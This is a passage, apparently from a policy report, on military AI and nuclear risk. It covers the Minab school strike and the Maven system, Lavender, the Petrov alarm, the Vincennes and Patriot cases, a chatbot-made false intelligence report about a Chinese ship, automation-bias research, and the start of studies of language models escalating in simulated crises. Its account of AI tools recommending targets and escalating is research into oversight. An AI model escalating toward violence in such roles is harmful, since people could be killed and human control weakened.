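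| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | Remarks by an American official | United States | Nothing |

The Political Declaration calls for states to test military AI, train the people who use it, review its legality and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The first version, from February 2023, also included a call for human control over nuclear decisions, but the version that states endorsed that November left this out. Britain, France and the United States had already made the nuclear commitment together in 2022, and China accepted a narrower one in the statement with Biden.

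In November 2025, the United Nations disarmament committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for the resolution on AI in nuclear command, which asks for human control of nuclear weapons. Most of the states that supported it have no nuclear weapons, while the United States and Russia, which have the most warheads, voted against it.

Kahn had proposed in 2022 that all five major nuclear powers jointly declare that a human must confirm any launch. She argued that they would give up nothing, since they all did this already. That makes the promise easier to get, but it would change nothing at first and would help only by making a later reversal more awkward. On November 19, 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents had an obvious opportunity to make this promise. Their joint text, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises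 a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

The U.S.-China AI incident channel is the closest equivalent of the hotline. Both governments announced it after Xi's visit to Washington in September, in almost the same words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The main difference was that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The 1971 agreement specified both for nuclear accidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries were still developing the channel on November 12, and that it would cover serious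 incidents with each country's own models.

The new AI safety channel between China and the US might not cover a clash between drones. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China also announced in September that the two sides would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. If an AI-enabled weapon fired by mistake, officials might first have to work out which channel to use.

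The Shenzhen understanding is the broadest of the five and has the least backing. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described it on television the day after Trump and Xi met. According to AsiaOne, he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would prohibit a drone from choosing its own target, but under the second, a general could approve a campaign and leave every target after that to software. That would be compatible with the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command.

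China's published account supports neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain "under human control" but does not mention an agreement on its military use. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the same gathering. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Xi may well have agreed to something privately, but the public record contains no rule for a Chinese officer to follow.

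Kahn also suggested that states promise to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles other than missiles. This promise would be easier to check because an inspector can see whether a submarine has room for a crew. The US Air Force has indicated that its B-21 bomber, which can fly with or without a crew, will carry nuclear weapons only when a human is flying it. But Russia would have to give up Poseidon, a nuclear-capable underwater drone it has been developing.

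## Rare nuclear alerts compared with routine AI use

Risk depends on both how many states have these systems and how often they use them. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American command posts conferred about possible threats roughly twice a week. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war. They chose the targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence data and recommends targets. Although judging a warning and approving a strike are different tasks, an error rate that is tolerable for two decisions a week may be too high for a thousand a day.

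### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose, for illustration, that a force makes 1,000 AI-supported decisions a day and gets one in 100,000 seriously wrong. It would make a serious error about every 100 days. Warning teams that handled 100 alerts a year with the same error rate would make one about every thousand years.

Most errors don't start wars, so the yearly risk also depends on how often an error escalates:

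yearly risk ≈ decisions a year × error rate × chance that an error escalates

If one serious error in 1,000 leads to a major war, the annual risk of such a war is 365,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/1,000, or about 0.37%. Over 81 years, the chance of at least one is roughly one in four. The next table shows how accurate a force would have to be to keep the annual risk at 0.1%.

| Decisions a year | Highest tolerable error rate if 1 error in 1,000 escalates | Highest tolerable error rate if 1 error in 100 escalates |
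|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 365,000 | 1 in 365,000 | 1 in 3.65 million |

A force that makes ten times as many decisions must cut either its error rate or the share of errors that escalate to a tenth of what it was to keep its risk the same. Its error rate may rise instead, because people have less time for each decision. If doubling the number of decisions also doubles the error rate, the number of errors quadruples.

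The formula also ignores timing. One faulty update could cause fifty errors in a single day and none for the rest of the year. Fifty strikes on the wrong targets in one day would look much more like a deliberate attack than the same fifty spread over a year, so each would be more likely to lead to escalation.

American strikes in Iran were most frequent at the start of the war. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports 5,500 strikes in the first eleven days, or 500 a day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. By July, the target list was mostly exhausted. There were more targeting decisions than strikes, because people and software also assess many targets that nobody attacks.

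At least one of those strikes was a grave error. If it was the only one, the error rate was about one in 13,000, nearly eight times the rate in the illustration. Outsiders cannot tell how much higher the true rate was.

### What went wrong at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Much of what is known comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Torpey (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech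 Contributed to U.S. Strike*.

The first failure was stale data. American databases listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances apparently cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

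Rushing made the outdated record harder to catch. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and Torpey reports that the pace left less time for further checks. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's remaining teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched. One person checking 1,000 targets in a twelve-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each, while ten people would have about seven minutes. Planners choose fixed targets in advance, so the review could have taken more than a day. But it is unclear whether Central Command did an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

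The AI's contribution is harder to determine. No public evidence shows that Maven misread an image or invented a fact. The site was entered with a false label, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials who blamed the people who had compiled the target list. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

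The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September nevertheless listed overreliance on Maven among the causes. Some users expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. This is compatible with Albergotti's account, because software can contribute to an error without malfunctioning if people check less when they think it is checking for them.

Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Air Force Times quotes older Pentagon data, from a 2024 report, that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are probably out of date, and the failure at Minab was not in recognising objects.

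The remedy depends on which part failed. If one record in 1,000 is out of date and nobody checks the records, software that makes no mistakes of its own will still send missiles to one wrong place, on average, on a day with 1,000 targets. A better model would reduce that number only if it also checked its inputs.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Planners use more public information and follow stricter rules for refreshing old targets. One person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. But Maven still cannot correct the official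 databases, so a bad record caught today could mislead another planner later.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Israel's Lavender system appears to be a clearer case of error by the software itself. It scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Lavender was wrong up to 10% of the time and that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices.

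Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote the original report in April 2024, that Lavender had at one point marked about 37,000 people. They said they often spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The reported figures imply that Lavender marked up to 3,700 people by mistake. Checking the target's sex could have caught only the mistakes in which Lavender had marked a woman. The Israeli army disputed this account, calling the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently.

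A 10% error rate is ten thousand times the rate in the illustration. According to Abraham's sources, the figure came from a manual check of several hundred cases, after which the army approved wide use of the system. If so, the army measured the error rate and accepted it before relying on the software.

### What repetition can teach

Nuclear command has never had enough real alerts to measure a very low error rate. Showing that serious errors happen less than once in 100,000 decisions takes about 300,000 decisions without a serious error. A force that makes 1,000 decisions a day could collect that many in ten months, while warning teams with 100 alerts a year would need 3,000 years.

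Routine use also lets an organisation fix a fault and see whether the fix works. This is the best argument that AI-enabled forces could become safer than nuclear command ever was, but they have to keep a system unchanged long enough to learn about it. If a new model arrives every thirty days, each version will make about 30,000 decisions. Even if a version makes no serious errors in that time, this shows only that its rate of serious errors is probably below one in 10,000.

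They also have to find out which decisions were wrong. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that this matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and a force that does not review its operations cannot tell whether its tools are helping.

A strike in Syria in 2019 shows how difficult this can be. During the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that the attack killed two men and maimed their friend, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, Maven correctly detected the vehicle,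 but people misjudged it as hostile. If the military does not accept that the men were civilians, it will record the strike as a success and learn the wrong lesson from it.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the United States introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software reduced civilian harm. The government keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders cannot separate its effect from other changes in the campaign.

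Correction was slow after Minab. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an incident. If the changes to Maven came after the first 38 days of the war, they came too late to affect more than 13,000 strikes. The false alarm of November 1979 killed nobody, yet it led the government to pay for a separate test site. The alarm's rarity may have helped by making it hard to treat as routine, but a government also has more to hide after killing children than after a computer fault.

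In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson suggests a way to make correction depend less on whether officials are willing to act. Software companies sometimes set an "error budget", an agreed level of failure. If a service exceeds it, the company releases nothing new until engineers understand the problem. Hudson points out that the Pentagon has no public rule requiring a similar pause after grave civilian harm. A military error budget would be easier to apply to software updates than to the fighting itself, because an enemy would keep fighting during a pause.

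### How people get used to near misses

Repetition can also make people careless. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or had a problem that did no harm because of good luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much higher than the one whose mission failed.

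In another experiment, participants controlling a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when a severe sandstorm was very likely. They knew that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. About three-quarters of those told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of those given no such history. Both groups gave the same estimate of the risk, but those who knew about the earlier escapes were more comfortable with it.

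The participants' greater comfort is hard to defend as a reasoned update. A few safe trips through storms could be good reason to doubt a stated risk of 40%, but the participants did not say they doubted it. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more careful when it was clear how close a past near miss had come to causing damage. A military could use this by describing a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, instead of as proof that its safeguards held.

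These experiments involved hypothetical missions and storms, not military targeting, but routine approvals are well suited to producing the same effect. Suppose 100 reviewers share the 1,000 decisions a day in the illustration, ten each. If one decision in 100,000 contains a serious error, the force would have one about every 100 days, but each reviewer would encounter one only about every 27 years. A reviewer who starts skipping part of the check will probably never see any harm from it. The organisation can learn from its errors only if it collects reports of them and shares those reports with people who have never encountered one.

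### Trust over the life of a technology

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives a more hopeful account of how experience affects trust in a technology. Horowitz describes three periods. At first, people expect more from the technology than it can deliver, and automation bias is most dangerous. His examples include the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Then accidents and disappointment make people trust the technology less than it deserves. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to repeating rifles that already worked well. Finally, once people have enough knowledge and experience, their trust matches how well the technology performs.

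The Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag stale records fit the first period. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn have also found that people with a little knowledge of AI tend to be overconfident in it, which supports Horowitz's advice to train users before they rely on a system.

Horowitz calls his model notional and acknowledges that accidents can set adoption back. Trusting a warning program too much or too little can be dangerous in nuclear command. An officer who trusts it too much may believe a false alarm, while one who trusts it too little may ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz suggests that slightly too much doubt could be useful in missile detection, as a hedge against automation bias.

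The weak point is the assumption that experience leads to well-matched trust. It does so when users see their mistakes, but Dillon and Tinsley's participants became bolder after near misses that caused no visible damage. The technology also has to stay similar enough for the experience to apply, and people who have learned one model's weaknesses may have to start again with the next. In early warning, the third period, when trust is well matched, may never arrive. Developers have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so they have to train the software on simulated ones, and officers have few real alarms on which to compare its assessments with their own.

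### From small engagements to a crisis between nuclear powers

A force with an excellent record in routine engagements may still fail in a rare crisis. Suppose one decision in 10,000 takes place in a confrontation with a nuclear rival, where errors matter most, and the error rate there is 100 times higher than usual. The overall error rate would rise by only about 1%, too little for anyone to notice.

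The rate would probably differ against China, which could jam, deceive or hack American systems better than Iran could. If both sides relied on AI, each would also be reacting to the other's software. In a crisis, leaders would have to judge whether the other side was preparing to attack or trying to back down, and more than 13,000 strikes on known sites offer little practice at that.

The strikes provide even less evidence about the chance that an error escalates to nuclear war, since Iran has no nuclear weapons. The mistaken plan to board a Chinese ship may be more informative than thousands of uneventful strikes, because it involved a nuclear-armed rival.

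Some lessons from routine use should still apply, mainly those about how the force is organised. A database with no link to an analyst's notes, or a review team of one person, would be just as dangerous in a war over Taiwan. Bad habits could carry over too, since many of the officers who learned to approve targets quickly in Iran would presumably serve in the next war.

A military could prepare for rare cases by planting fake ones in its routine work. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Their X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a gun to an ordinary suitcase and record whether the screener notices. Targeting staff could occasionally receive a record of a school labelled as a barracks, with a block that prevents a strike on it. This would measure how often reviewers catch an outdated record on a busy day, and would give each of them more than one chance in 27 years to find a serious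 error. It would not reproduce the fear and confusion of a nuclear crisis, or the behaviour of an opponent trying to fool them.

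## What human judgement added, and when a human check fails

In September 1983, at a tense moment, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a realistic warning of attack and correctly rejected it. No drill can fully reproduce a crisis like that. People who want to keep humans in the decision chain cite his decision more than any other, so his exact contribution matters.

### The night of September 26, 1983

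Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where officers checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight an alarm sounded. A satellite had reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and reports of four more launches followed. A few weeks earlier a Soviet pilot had shot down a South Korean airliner, and the United States was preparing to put new missiles in Europe. Petrov had about ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

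The probable cause was sunlight. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellite viewed the American missile fields at a very shallow angle. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and some high clouds over Montana lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight at the satellite. Its infrared sensors registered the glare as the heat of rocket engines, and more "launches" appeared as other clouds began to reflect. All five warnings therefore had one cause, so the last four did not confirm the first. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite, over the Atlantic, to watch the same fields from a different angle.

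Petrov knew two things that the software did not take into account. He had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles would have left most of the Soviet arsenal free to retaliate. He also knew the warning system well because his main job was improving its software, and the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. In 1999 he told the *Washington Post* that this had been a gut decision, with odds of fifty-fifty at best.

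The number of missiles was better evidence than those odds suggest. Suppose an alarm is equally likely to be real or false. If one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds that this alarm is false are 50 to 1 (0.5 ÷ 0.01). But if one real attack in five would start with a handful of missiles aimed at the leadership, the odds fall to 2.5 to 1. Petrov's reasoning therefore depended on the accuracy of his briefings about American plans.

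Russia Matters gives the lack of any ground radar detection as another reason for Petrov's decision, but the timing makes this doubtful. Forden and colleagues put the warning time at up to 15 minutes before impact for the radars and perhaps 30 for the satellites. The radars therefore could not have detected a missile until about 15 minutes after launch, when Petrov's ten minutes were already over. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* also says that radar would have picked up the missiles only minutes later. Empty radar screens could confirm his judgment afterwards, but when he decided, they would have been empty even in a real attack.

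Sources also disagree about how much depended on Petrov. Russia Matters states that the alerts went to the General Staff automatically, while Forden and colleagues consider this only possible. If the alerts did go there automatically, Petrov could not block them and could only give his opinion of them. At least three levels of command stood above his bunker: the headquarters of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Soviet planners had also designed their forces mainly to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. If a warning had been confirmed, the leadership would probably have issued a preliminary command to ready the forces, then waited for nuclear explosions before launching.

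Petrov therefore probably prevented a dangerous alert rather than a nuclear war. Nobody can be sure, because the Soviet Union was working towards a faster response, and if he had confirmed the false alarm, his report would have reached nervous leaders at a time of high tension.

Petrov was only partly free to report a malfunction. A senior commander praised him at first, but investigators then pressed him about why he had not written everything down as it happened. Petrov believed they wanted a scapegoat, because blaming the equipment would have implicated its influential designers. He also told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were career soldiers trained to obey, and that any of them would have reported an attack. If he was right, the outcome depended partly on who was on duty.

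### Whether a machine would have chosen worse

*How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings, argues that AI might have started a nuclear war in Petrov's place. If AI had existed during the Cold War and had learned from the doctrine, procedures and hypothetical scenarios of the time, it would have tended to recommend a forceful response, because these sources often favoured one.

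The commentary applies this to three crises. In 1962 almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet positions in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade and private diplomacy. In September 1983 Petrov rejected the alarm. That November, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, Soviet forces prepared real nuclear weapons because they feared the exercise was cover for an attack. An American general, Leonard Perroots, advised against responding in kind.

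The Cuban missile crisis gives the argument its best support. A model trained to reproduce expert advice would have learned from people who wanted to bomb, and no sensor could show that the missiles in Cuba lacked nuclear warheads. But most of the human advisers gave the more dangerous advice. It helped that the president had the authority to reject it, and a president could reject an AI's advice too. The crisis is therefore a strong reason not to let AI make the decision, but a weaker reason not to let it advise.

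Petrov's case fits the argument less well, because the doctrine he had learned led him to the right answer. His briefings had described a massive attack, so he dismissed an alarm showing five missiles. An AI trained on the same briefings might also have classed the alarm as odd, and even a simple rule that flagged very small attacks as doubtful would have caught it. Brookings assumes that Soviet doctrine called for immediate retaliation, which is doubtful for 1983. The real software's behaviour is better evidence, since it classified reflections as missiles. Its designers had not foreseen those reflections and had not built it to consider whether such an attack made sense.

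Perroots's decision may also have owed less to insight than Brookings suggests. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the secret record and found that the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Nobody had told them how worried Moscow might be. With better information, they might have raised the alert or worked harder to calm things down. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were.

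In all three examples somebody chose well, so Brookings is comparing some of the best human decisions on record with an imaginary machine of average quality. A fairer comparison would include cases in which people chose badly. Brookings concedes that people will not always show restraint and that very good AI might do better than some of them. It also sensibly concludes from the Cuban missile crisis that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war should cover conventional strikes on nuclear-capable weapons.

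### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

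Navy investigators wrote that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Once someone had identified the plane as an F-14, others interpreted what they saw and heard to fit. A crewman looked for the flight in a list of airline schedules and missed it. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so officers relied on colleagues to call it out. They also had a recent reason to fear waiting. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate *Stark*, which did not fire back, and killed 37 sailors. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, was watching the same airliner and judged it harmless.

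Petrov and the crew of the *Vincennes* both relied on their expectations of what an attack would look like. Petrov's expectations happened to fit the facts, but the crew's contradicted data on their own consoles. The *Vincennes* case supports the view that machines can limit human error. Software that warned the captain the aircraft was climbing might have saved 290 lives, and it would not have needed authority to fire.

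Crews of the American Patriot air-defence system made the opposite mistake in Iraq in 2003, when they accepted a machine's wrong assessment. On March 23 a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's identification signal was not working, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. A British inquiry found that the battery's data link had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could not compare their picture with anyone else's. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

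Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how a false missile track appeared and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, without any further human decision.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in its 2005 report on the Patriot that the system's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. The crews had good reason to be more suspicious, because friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, while the Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software detected every enemy missile but misclassified one friendly flight in 1,000, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so only 18% of its alarms would be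 real (9 ÷ 50). At one misclassification in 10,000, the share would still be only about 69%. A crew that has seen good test results may not realise how often an accurate system's alarms are false when real attacks are rare, and real attacks are far rarer in nuclear warning.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A chatbot's error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. The original CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relied on four anonymous sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into the chatbot. According to Schuler's (2026) summary of the story, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined this with public information and classified signals intelligence and misidentified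 the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

The passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) cite all four sources for the plan to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with a third source, said that military planes were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and made the remark about almost starting a war. The evidence that an operation was close is stronger than the evidence for that remark, which is one person's judgment about how China would have reacted.

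According to CNN, officials who examined the report more closely just before the operation found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. CNN does not identify the officials or explain why they took a closer look. If it was a routine review, the same step might catch the next error, but that is less certain if the discovery depended on one official's hunch.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one, though a former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the manifest information originated, did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according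 to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

People were involved at every stage of this episode. The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest, and the officers who planned the boarding could have asked where the claim came from. The report's familiar format probably made them less likely to check. In June 1980 the false attack appeared as random numbers, which made officers suspicious, but a language model can present a false claim in the same fluent prose as a true one. A second use of AI then removed any remaining signs of the claim's origin. Schuler adds that the American military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

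Unlike Petrov, the officials who caught the mistake could go back to the original intelligence, and they had time to do so because a ship moves slowly.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. People miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or they follow a wrong instruction although other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flying task with or without an automated aid. The gauges were always right, but the aid sometimes failed. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time.

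Professionals make these errors too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all shut down the engine, even though the other instruments showed nothing wrong, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. A follow-up in 2001 found that crews of two did no better than pilots flying alone. This suggests that the two-person rule in nuclear command, which protects against a rogue officer, may do little against a misleading screen.

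In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, 12 of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestions were correct, the radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly, whatever their experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

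*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examined the question in a setting closer to war, using a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and then identified aircraft from pictures. After their first answer, some received a recommendation, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The descriptions also varied in how competent they made the adviser sound.

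People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were overconfident in it, and this overconfidence levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants also relied more on advice when the task was harder or when the adviser sounded competent. They were members of the public looking at pictures, so the effect may differ in size among trained officers. The pattern is still a warning for armies that give staff a short introduction to AI before putting it into daily use.

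In a newer study using a chatbot, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and secretly controlled whether the AI assistant was right. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong, than among people who had no assistant. Using it also made people more confident, even after its mistakes. Payment for correct answers and immediate feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) overstates the finding when it says people rely on AI even when they know it is wrong. The results show only that people often fail to notice the mistakes.

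Chatbots can also reinforce a user's existing suspicion. In a Princeton experiment, 557 people tried to find a hidden rule about numbers by testing guesses. Those who used an ordinary chatbot mostly received examples that fitted their guess, so they became more confident without getting closer to the rule. People who received random examples that followed the rule found it about five times as often. An analyst who already suspects a ship and asks a chatbot about its cargo could likewise become more confident without better evidence, though nothing in the CNN story indicates that this one did.

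### When a person is a check

A little arithmetic shows what a human reviewer has to achieve. Let *e* be the share of a program's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The share of decisions that are still wrong after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

A reviewer who approves everything has a *c* and an *f* of zero, so the error rate stays at *e*. Another reviewer might catch 35% of errors, as the students who received wrong instructions did, and wrongly reject one correct output in 200. If the program is wrong 10% of the time, this reviewer cuts the error rate to about 7%. If the program improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate slightly, to about 1.1%.

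This calculation counts every error equally, which is rarely right for weapons. If wrongly stopping an action does a tenth of the harm of wrongly approving one, the reviewer of the better program still cuts the total harm by about 30%. A reviewer is therefore most valuable where waiting does little harm and firing by mistake does a lot.

The conditions that raise *c* differed greatly across the four best-documented cases.

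| Case | Evidence for checking the threat | Time to use it | Pressure to believe the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Briefings about American plans, and radar data some minutes later | About 10 minutes | A tense year and five successive warnings |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Altitude and civilian code on the ship's own consoles | About 7 minutes | A gun battle and the memory of the *Stark* |
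| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Very little, without a data link | About 1 minute | Fear for the battery, and training to trust the software |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | The manifest and the original intelligence | Unknown, but long enough for a second look | A war in progress and an official format |

Without evidence from outside the system, a reviewer can only repeat the machine's judgment. The Patriot crew were nearly in this position, as were the Israeli officers who reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each person Lavender had marked. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that calling a more senior command post cannot settle anything if the people there don't know how an AI system generated the picture on the screen. A report should therefore show which parts came from AI and link each claim to its original source, so that a reader can check that record instead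 of the prose.

The crew of the *Vincennes* had evidence and several minutes to assess it, but still misidentified the aircraft. Nobody on board had the task of looking for signs that it was harmless. The captain of the *Sides*, who was not in the middle of a gun battle, saw those signs. A reviewer who is away from the action and forms an opinion before seeing the machine's is less likely to absorb everyone else's expectations. Such a review takes extra time, so it suits a planned strike or a boarding better than an air-defence crew with one minute to decide.

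Reviewers also need to know how the system fails. Petrov knew because he worked on the software. Few officers will have his background, but trainers can show them real mistakes made by the system they use, and do so again whenever an update changes it. General warnings about automation bias seem to help less.

Finally, a reviewer must be able to stop the process without first proving that the machine is wrong. The American checklists of 1980 did not include this option. An armed force could add it and state what happens next, usually a pause while someone consults another source. It could also promise not to punish officers who use the option honestly and turn out to be mistaken, since even Petrov, who was right, faced an investigation.

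## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

An armed force that cannot find enough careful reviewers may be tempted to give some of their work to software. The safety of doing so depends partly on whether the software would hold back in a crisis, as Kennedy and Petrov did. Researchers cannot test this in a real nuclear crisis, so they have put large language models in charge of imaginary countries and recorded the models' choices.

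Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight copies of a model each governed an invented nation for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each action scored −2 for de-escalation, 0 for carrying on as before, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence or 60 for using nuclear weapons, so it took thirty de-escalatory actions to offset one nuclear strike.

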